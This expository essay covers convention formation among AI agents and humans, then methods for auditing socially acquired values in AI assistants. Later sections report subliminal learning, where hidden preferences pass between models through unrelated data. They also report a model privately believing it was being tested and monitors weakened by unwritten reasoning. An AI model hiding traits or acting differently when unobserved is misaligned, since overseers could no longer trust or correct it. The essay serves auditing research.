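The agents from standard training had developed private codes. One agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play discourages such codes by shuffling the names of the colours separately for each player during training, so a code that depends on a particular colour stops working. The extra task of predicting whether a card was playable also helped, apparently because it encouraged agents to rely on what they knew about the cards.

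Scores with training partners hardly changed, so more transparent play worked about as well as the private codes. The agents also became easier for people to play with. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an agent trained with other-play and the extra task, and 9.15 with a leading agent trained without other-play.

These results are six years old, but the problem remains. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which tests agents with partners modelled on records of human Hanabi games, found that coordinating with people is difficult. Language models might find it easier, since they can read the rules and think about what a stranger would do. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested this with very simple games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026).

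In one of them, the first player sees either a cat or a dog, and the second player has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can signal by switching a light on or off, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the second player can see the animal. Removing the wall guarantees a net gain of 5 points. If the second player always guesses and reads the signal correctly with probability *q*, signalling earns 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) on average, which is more than 5 only if *q* is above 0.75. Strangers have no agreed meaning for the light, so *q* is about 0.5 and signalling earns nothing on average.

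Pairs of different models nevertheless signalled often and scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", which worked when it played with itself, but GPT-5.2 reasoned that the natural meaning was "dog". Gemini acknowledged in its reasoning that neither meaning was better, then signalled anyway. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall.

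The models didn't reliably share a convention with their own copies either. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical model, it removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. The rest of the time, it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Newer models aren't consistently better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

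### Conventions in populations of language models

Strangers who meet only once have no chance to develop a convention. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game repeatedly. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if their letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, but nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group or rewarded it for group-wide agreement.

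At first, most pairs failed to match. In a test of one model with two letters, an agent that had matched once repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that had failed switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. Once a letter gained a lead, agents using it matched more often and kept it, while the others switched. With ten letters, three of the four models reached a group-wide convention within about 15 rounds, and groups of 200 agents also reached one.

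Some letters won much more often than others, even though the letters are equally good and would be expected to win about equally often, as in the urn. This was partly because some models preferred certain letters from the start, but Flint Ashery and colleagues found that groups could develop a preference even when individual agents had none.

In Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, an agent with no memories chose M over Q 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The share was 48.7% at the second encounter and 56.3% at the third. Some of the imbalance came from how agents responded to two failures in a row. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, went back to M 84.8% of the time. After the reverse sequence, an agent went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Testing an agent without memories couldn't reveal this difference, but interaction put agents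 in these situations and amplified the resulting lead. When groups of this model started by unanimously using the weaker letter, they drifted to the stronger one without outside pressure.

Here, shared training has the same effect as the outside archive. Groups have different histories, but their members all respond with the same slight bias, so the groups tend to reach the same convention.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that the effect grows with group size. They recorded how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible set of memories, then used these probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly. A few early coincidences could put either word in the lead in small groups, but in larger groups they tended to cancel out and the bias decided the result. As they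 enlarged groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100%. The size at which chance stopped mattering ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

The direction of the bias can differ between models. When groups of agents chose between "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although individual agents of all four models started with nearly identical preferences. A firm that used one model everywhere might therefore see little variation between large offices but a surprisingly large change after switching to another developer's model.

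Limiting which agents interact can bring variation back. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the naming game 432 times with 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each connected to only three others. More competing letters survived in networks that were centralised or had tight local clusters than in more evenly mixed ones. With longer memories, agents in the clustered networks settled faster, but on different letters. So two departments of the same office could keep different conventions even if all their assistants were copies of one model.

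### Children and the adults around them

The best evidence that how people treat one another varies with their community comes from studies of children in different societies. In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019) let 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults choose between taking two rewards for themselves and taking one and giving the other to an anonymous person who wasn't there. The participants came from eight societies, including foraging groups, small farming communities and large cities.

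Before choosing, the adults and some of the children watched a local adult say on video that both options were fine. Among adults, 54% of the Americans shared, compared with 20% of the Shuar in Ecuador and 20% of the Hadza in Tanzania. Adults were more likely to share if they thought generosity was the more correct norm. They were also more likely to share if other adults in their society thought so, whatever their own view. Children's choices began to follow those of local adults at about age eight, and did so reliably from about ten.

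Other children heard either that sharing was right or that keeping both rewards was right. Averaged over ages and societies, the generous message multiplied the odds of sharing by about 4.3 compared with the neutral video, and the selfish message cut them to a little over a third. A child with a 30% chance of sharing after the neutral video would have about a 65% chance after the generous one and a 13% chance after the selfish one. House and colleagues found that this responsiveness developed in broadly the same way across the six societies where they tested it, though it appeared earlier in Berlin and Phoenix. The children seem to have learned in similar ways from different norms.

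The pattern had exceptions. In Pune in India and on Tanna in Vanuatu, older children shared less than adults did. Adults in both places disagreed about which norm was correct, so the children may not have had a clear example to follow. In Berlin, hardly any of the children who saw the neutral video were old enough for the adult pattern to appear.

These societies didn't start alike, so their differences aren't necessarily idiosyncrasies in the sense used here. *How to become good*, Silk and House's account of the research for general readers, notes that adults in an earlier study of 15 small-scale societies gave more where communities were larger and more involved in markets. People who often deal with strangers may have more use for a norm of generosity towards them. If so, their circumstances explain part of the variation, leaving less to be explained by historical accident.

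It is also unclear how much of the variation is in values. Silk and House interpret their results as children internalising local norms, but the experiment measured one choice made just after a video. Since a stranger could change that choice within a minute, the children may have been trying to do what they thought people there expected. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment* likewise reports that children adapt to local norms of generosity after brief exposure. It also describes Hadza camps that kept different levels of cooperation although people often moved between them. If newcomers adjust to each camp, these differences can last without anyone having a fixed level of generosity.

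### Variation in conventions and in moral values

More is at stake in a norm about sharing than in a date format, because the norm affects who goes without. Most of the evidence from machines concerns choices like the date format. A group that agrees on the letter M has not come to value M, and a group that settles on "his" in a naming game has not adopted a view about men. The word "norm" can obscure this. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes one research tradition that considers a norm to have emerged once enough agents follow it, whether or not anyone enforces it.

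Vinitsky and colleagues' berry-growing agents are a closer example of moral variation, since some groups came to enforce planting a colour that no member preferred. Groups of artificial agents can therefore enforce different norms that affect their welfare, but this doesn't show that they would differ over whether to hurt each other.

Human norms about harm vary less between groups than norms about dress. Heyes notes that required clothing has ranged from penis sheaths to powdered wigs, while most societies forbid killing and assault and encourage sharing and helping. One possible reason, based on the urn, is that harmful acts have similar consequences everywhere, so different groups get similar feedback about them, while only a group's own habits make one style of dress better than another. If that is right, the ten offices should agree more about whether to leak their own contracts, which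 would damage any of them, than about how to name files.

The argument works only if the consequences reach the people who do the punishing. Heyes adds that societies differ widely in how much harm they tolerate, especially harm to women and outsiders. This might be because the victims often have little influence over what the group punishes. Suppliers are outsiders to an office, so ten offices might all teach their assistants to protect the firm's contracts but differ a good deal in whether they teach them to protect a supplier's confidential prices as carefully.

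### Different readings of the same text

A written rule could settle the date format in all ten offices at once, but specification has its own sources of variation, including whatever it leaves open. Hu and colleagues' Hanabi agents all played by the same rules for the same score, yet agents trained separately by the standard method could hardly play together, because the score didn't favour one code over another.

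Another source of variation is interpretation. The models in the light game had read the same description but disagreed about what a lit bulb naturally meant. Hayler and colleagues saw similar disagreements when they asked models to write complete programs for both players. Some programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant "cat". Many others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so an unlit bulb meant "cat". Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

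In another game, players had to choose the same lever. One lever paid slightly more than the others, and a different one had a big red arrow on it. Either would have been a sensible choice if everyone had made it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever that paid more, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six of its runs.

Hayler and colleagues then tried to fix this with a specification. They gave every agent the same short text, which told it to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention. In the game with the light, agents now consistently removed the wall. The text reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2, but it helped much less with models that wrote complete programs. It also made agents too cautious. They kept choosing the safe option even in games that gave them time to develop a convention together.

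None of these experiments compares how much agents vary when they follow a written rule with how much they vary when they learn from colleagues. The results suggest that the answer would depend on which agents the firm compared. Ten copies of one model would probably interpret a written rule about file names in much the same way, so having them learn from colleagues in ten different offices instead would add variation. But if one office used assistants from three developers, each might interpret the rule differently, and learning from the same colleagues could make them more alike.

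## How well outsiders can inspect socially acquired values

If a firm's assistants had learned from colleagues in ten offices, the firm would eventually need to find out what the assistants had learned. An insurer might ask, or a supplier whose prices had been emailed to the wrong person. There are several reasons to expect that acquiring values socially makes an agent's choices in new situations harder for an outsider to predict.

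### Why these values may be harder to read

Suppose one assistant is given a written rule by its developer, and another learns its values through social interaction, with no written record of what it was supposed to learn. An auditor can check whether the first assistant follows its rule, but can't tell whether an unexpected refusal by the second is a mistake. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes easier auditing and revision as an advantage of training models on written principles.

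Many different rules can fit the same observed behaviour. Suppose five yes-or-no facts about a request might matter, such as whether the document is a draft and whether the recipient is a supplier. That makes 32 kinds of request. If an auditor has seen what the assistant does with 20 of them, 2^12 = 4,096 possible rules still fit, one for each combination of yes-or-no decisions on the other 12. Most of these rules are very complicated, so she could reasonably guess that the assistant follows a simple one. But an agent that learned from scattered reactions may have picked up an odd exception that no designer would have written.

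Even a complete record of what an agent does now may not reveal what it will do later. Brennan and colleagues point out that their tally-keeping agent could make the same choices by comparing two scores, one for each action. After 100 lessons in discretion, the tally-keeper leaks about 1% of the time. An agent with fixed scores of 0 for leaking and 4.62 for withholding leaks at the same rate if it chooses by the standard logistic formula. After a hundred contrary encounters, the tally-keeper would leak half the time, while the agent with fixed scores would still leak about 1% of the time.

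They also describe a population in which no agent learns. Each copy has its own fixed inclination, and copies that choose wrongly leave no successors. If the starting inclinations have a suitable spread, the population's average behaviour changes just as the tally-keeper's does. An auditor who looked only at averages might conclude that an office had taught its assistants discretion when it had been replacing the ones that chose wrongly.

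Some norms exist only in a group of agents. For example, ten assistants might each keep contracts confidential only because the other nine would object to a leak. An auditor who tested each assistant alone would find that all ten leak contracts, even though none of them do when they are together.

### Why specified values are not much easier

An auditor can learn from a written rule what the developer wanted, but she still has to find out what the model does. Guo and Wolfe needed hundreds of test conversations to estimate how often OpenAI's models followed the Model Spec. Developers also have reasons to move away from rules that are easy to check. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* quotes a passage from Anthropic's 2026 constitution in which the company accepts that clear rules are predictable and easy to evaluate, but warns that they can "lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly".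 An auditor has less text to check a model against when the model relies on judgment, regardless of who taught it.

Learning values socially also leaves records. Colleagues often rebuke someone for leaking information where others can see it, and an email thread preserves what they wrote. If a language model keeps what it has learned in a memory file, the auditor can read the file, delete a line and see whether the assistant behaves differently, but she has no test this simple for values stored in a network's weights.

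It is harder to tell whether a language model learned a value through social interaction or from its training text. Like NormGym, *Reading the Room* (2026) avoids this problem by using arbitrary norms, 48 in all. Some, such as writing more than 400 words, come from a test of instruction-following, but here the model has to infer the norm from a community's interactions.

A firm could test whether its assistant learns norms from colleagues by inventing one. Staff in one office could start insisting that every email subject line end with the name of a colour, and the auditor could check whether the assistant did the same. If it did, she would know that it learns from its colleagues, but she still wouldn't know whether it had learned discretion from them.

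### Watching what a group enforces

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) describes a hypothetical AI that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. They smoke the feathers and keep the arrows warm, although neither seems to make an arrow work better. An AI that worked out what arrows are for would probably skip these steps and so break the group's rules. The best evidence for these rules is that the others mock the one man who makes his arrows differently, with bright feathers and shafts well over two metres long.

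Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors argue that silly rules like these help people see whether a group still enforces its important ones. In their model, members don't know how many of the others are willing to punish violations. When two members meet, a rule applies, and each can see whether the other is a punisher. If the rule is important, a member who needs its protection gains 1 point when the other is a punisher and loses 1 point when the other isn't, so members benefit from belonging to the group only if more than half of them punish. Members gain or lose nothing in encounters under silly rules, but they get extra chances to learn who punishes.

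Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that 60% or 40% of an office would rebuke a leak. If she watches ten leaks and sees six rebukes, the higher figure becomes only 2.25 times as likely as the lower one. But if the office also has silly rules, and breaches of them make up nine out of ten violations, she sees 100 violations in the same period. If 60 of those draw a rebuke, the higher figure becomes more than 3,000 times as likely.

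Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members at each setting. In one test, 60% of members were punishers, but a shock had left everyone less sure of that figure. A confident member, whose estimate rests on the equivalent of 50 past encounters, lowers it from 60% to 59% after meeting one non-punisher. A member whose confidence has been shaken, with the equivalent of only two encounters, lowers it to 40% and may leave the group. When enforcement was little burden and nine in ten encounters concerned silly rules, about 75% of groups survived 250 rounds of important encounters, with about 50 members on average. With fewer silly rules, the groups that survived first lost most of their members.

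When the share of punishers had actually fallen to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which was better for their members because they could expect to lose by staying. The extra rules helped only when members were unsure how many punishers there were, and otherwise made them worse off. Köster and colleagues applied the idea of legible norms to multi-agent reinforcement learning, though the pointless taboo in their experiment also gave agents practice at punishing.

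The model describes what members believe, but an outsider could use the same evidence. Its weak point for an auditor is that it assumes someone who punishes one kind of violation punishes every kind. A colleague who corrects every misdated file may ignore it when the firm's best salesman leaks a contract, and then the auditor would learn very little about leaks from 90 reactions to file names.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn against treating every enforced rule as equally important. If an office issues 40 rebukes a month about dates and one about a leak, an auditor who counted rebukes would wrongly conclude that dates matter more to the office than confidentiality. An assistant that had to cut corners in a busy week would make a similar mistake if it relaxed every rule equally. Silly rules can differ between groups for no reason, so what the auditor learns about confidentiality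 in one office is a better guide to the next office than what she learns about dates.

The paper leaves open what happens when many artificial agents join a human group and ignore its silly rules. People might then have fewer reactions from which to judge whether anyone still enforces the rules that matter.

### Raising the value of the task

An auditor can watch an assistant and wait for cases that reveal its values, or she can create such cases by offering it increasingly valuable deals, as in the test for internalisation. Brennan and colleagues propose a controlled version, in which the agent's history and the importance of the rule stay fixed and only the value of the task varies. If the agent follows the rule just as often when the task is worth more, a bigger deal won't persuade it to break the rule.

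The test used simple learners and small neural networks that had learned from simulated people. The learners had seen tasks worth up to 3, and the test included tasks worth up to 6. The rule's importance stayed at 2.5, a level at which the simulated people never rewarded breaking it.

| Learner | Violations at familiar values (up to 3) | Violations at a value of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted to experience | 1% at a value of 1, then rising | 99.9% |
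| Tally-keeper | About 0.7% | 50% |
| Average over similar situations | Below 0.4% | 12% |
| Network that predicts what people reward, with replay | Low | 9% |
| Network that repeats its own rewarded actions, with replay | 0% | 69% |
| The same network without replay | 0% | 83% |

The last two networks performed perfectly as long as the tests stayed within their experience. An auditor therefore has to test an agent at stakes beyond those it has encountered, which requires knowing what those were. A developer can look this up for a training run, but for an assistant that has spent a year in an office, somebody would have to reconstruct it from the office's mail.

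A violation rate that stays flat across values isn't always reassuring either. The tally-keeper breaks the rule half the time at every unfamiliar value, because it treats each one as a new situation and uses its starting guess. Trying to help a network recognise the rule can also increase violations. When Brennan and colleagues gave a predicting network without replay an extra input marking the situations where people never rewarded the task, its violations at a value of 6 rose from 8% to 43%.

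These networks received the value of the task as a number. A language model would read about it in a request, and a request that mentions a ten-million-dollar deal may also sound more official or more like a trick. An auditor would have to vary the wording to be sure the model was responding to the money.

### Asking the agent and reading what it writes

The auditor could ask the second assistant which rules it follows. To test the answer, she could give one colleague only the assistant's account and another only the record of its past behaviour, then have both predict what it will do in 50 new cases. If the first colleague does no better than chance, the account is useless as evidence, however sincere it sounds. The models in NormGym wrote down many rules that their communities didn't have, which is some reason to doubt such accounts. Even an accurate account may play no part in guiding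 the agent, just as messages can vary with the situation but have no effect.

Training may make agents' accounts of themselves more reliable. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an April 2026 technique called introspection adapters, which trains a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. A similar technique for socially raised agents would presumably require training on agents with recorded upbringings.

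An auditor can also look for values in an agent's ordinary conversations. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang and colleagues had Claude identify the values an assistant expressed to users. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, applied the same method with a different model and checked its labels against people's. For each of 15 values, three annotators reviewed 100 replies that the model had labelled with it. At least one annotator agreed with the label for 99% of the replies labelled violent and 97% of those labelled deceptive, but for only 63% of those labelled discreet and 38% of those labelled empathetic. The annotators disagreed about whether any value was present in 46% of the replies.

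Arora and colleagues think empathy scored badly because people expect it of every language model and notice only unusual amounts of it. Discretion may also be hard to see, because it consists largely of what an assistant leaves out. If so, reading conversations would be better for catching bad values than for confirming discretion, the good value the firm cares about.

### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

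Even a complete record of praise and rebukes would miss any other ways agents influence each other. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a preference from data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which an experimenter tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then has it continue lists of three-digit numbers. Software discards any reply that contains anything else. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, trains only on the remaining lists, which don't include the instruction about cats. When the experimenter then asks for its favourite animal, the student may name cats much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurred reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models.

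Their explanation depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. Under certain conditions, training such a student on any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a direction similar to the one the teacher's weights moved in, and the student acquires the teacher's preference too. They found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much a teacher and student must share for a preference to pass between them, mainly in small models with 160 million parameters. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student became more likely than every control to name the teacher's animal, and how much that probability typically rose in those runs.

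| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is then usually tiny. It is strongest between copies of the same model, which a firm would have if it ran one model in all its offices. For the effect to occur, the firm would also have to train some assistants on what others had written, because the effect comes from changes to the weights and nobody has shown it in agents that only read each other's files.

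Tang and colleagues also investigated what carries the preference by replacing the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In one family of models, 40–92% of the effect survived, and in another, 5–36%. So some of the hidden signal may just be that the teacher uses certain numbers more often, which an auditor could detect by counting. But an auditor who found that a model used 417 too often would have no way of knowing that this indicated a preference for cats.

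Testing a teacher model for a bias doesn't reveal how much of that bias its students will pick up. In one version of their experiment, Tang and colleagues used invented documents to give teachers a preference, and students then learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. When the relevant statements came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teacher was about as biased, but its students picked up much less of the bias.

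Testing the student only for the teacher's preference is not enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which used 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours, reports that students also came to favour similar things, and often gained more of a related preference than of the teacher's own. More complicated traits can also be passed on. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students' accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% after training on data unrelated to the task.

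Researchers disagree about how robust this effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged, but not when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues did get transfer from whole-model training in one small model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student trained to like wolves mentioned them in 97.9% of replies when the prompt matched its training, but in only 0.9% when the prompt named a different assistant. This makes such preferences less likely to spread widely by accident, but an auditor who tested that student with the wrong prompt would have missed the preference.

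A fondness for wolves is not quite a value, and so far no experiment has shown agents passing on a norm of confidentiality this way. But spillover from one trait to another also occurs when the influence is not hidden. Arora and colleagues trained eight open models to express each of 15 values, using pairs of replies in which only one expressed the value and training the model to prefer that one. The models also began to express related values, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on positive values made the models safer, but training on any of the 15 values made their language more human-like and made them more inclined to validate and flatter the user.

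These results come from what models wrote, much of it about political topics, and don't show how agents would act. They do suggest that even when an agent's values are specified in a text, an auditor should also test for values that nobody specified. This reduces the advantage of having a text to check against, because auditors of socially raised agents have to test broadly anyway.

### Looking inside the agent

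Researchers may also be able to examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for a full account of how such models work. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains that the team now prioritizes work that could improve safety now or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

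One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' outputs and written reasoning may become less informative, which would weaken every method that relies on what an agent writes. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey reports that translating models' internal activity into text is proving feasible and that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but he doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

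*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) shows how such a translation can work. One copy of a language model describes a snapshot of the model's internal activity in words, and another copy tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the descriptions have to carry information about the activity. It doesn't directly require them to be true or readable, though in practice they read like plausible explanations. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method uncovered cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Auditors need this information to learn how an agent behaves when it thinks it is unobserved.

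Internal methods can also locate an acquired preference. Nief and colleagues restored most of the student's preference for cats or eagles by switching on their added weights only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its system prompt. Switching the weights on everywhere except at that word mostly removed the preference. But they knew which preference they were looking for. An auditor of the second assistant wouldn't, and even if she found that it represents the idea of confidentiality, she couldn't tell from that whether it cares about confidentiality or only keeps track of who does.

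Anthropic has tested auditors on a similar problem. One group trained a model to have a hidden objective that produced 52 behaviours. Four other teams received the model and a sample of its training data, and had to identify the underlying cause of one of the behaviours. Researchers could adapt this test to socially acquired values by placing an agent among scripted colleagues who teach it a known value, then giving the agent and the messages it exchanged with them to teams that don't know the value. In some runs, the colleagues could teach a norm that holds only while the agents are together. The teams would then need access to the whole group, because they might find no trace of the norm in any single agent.
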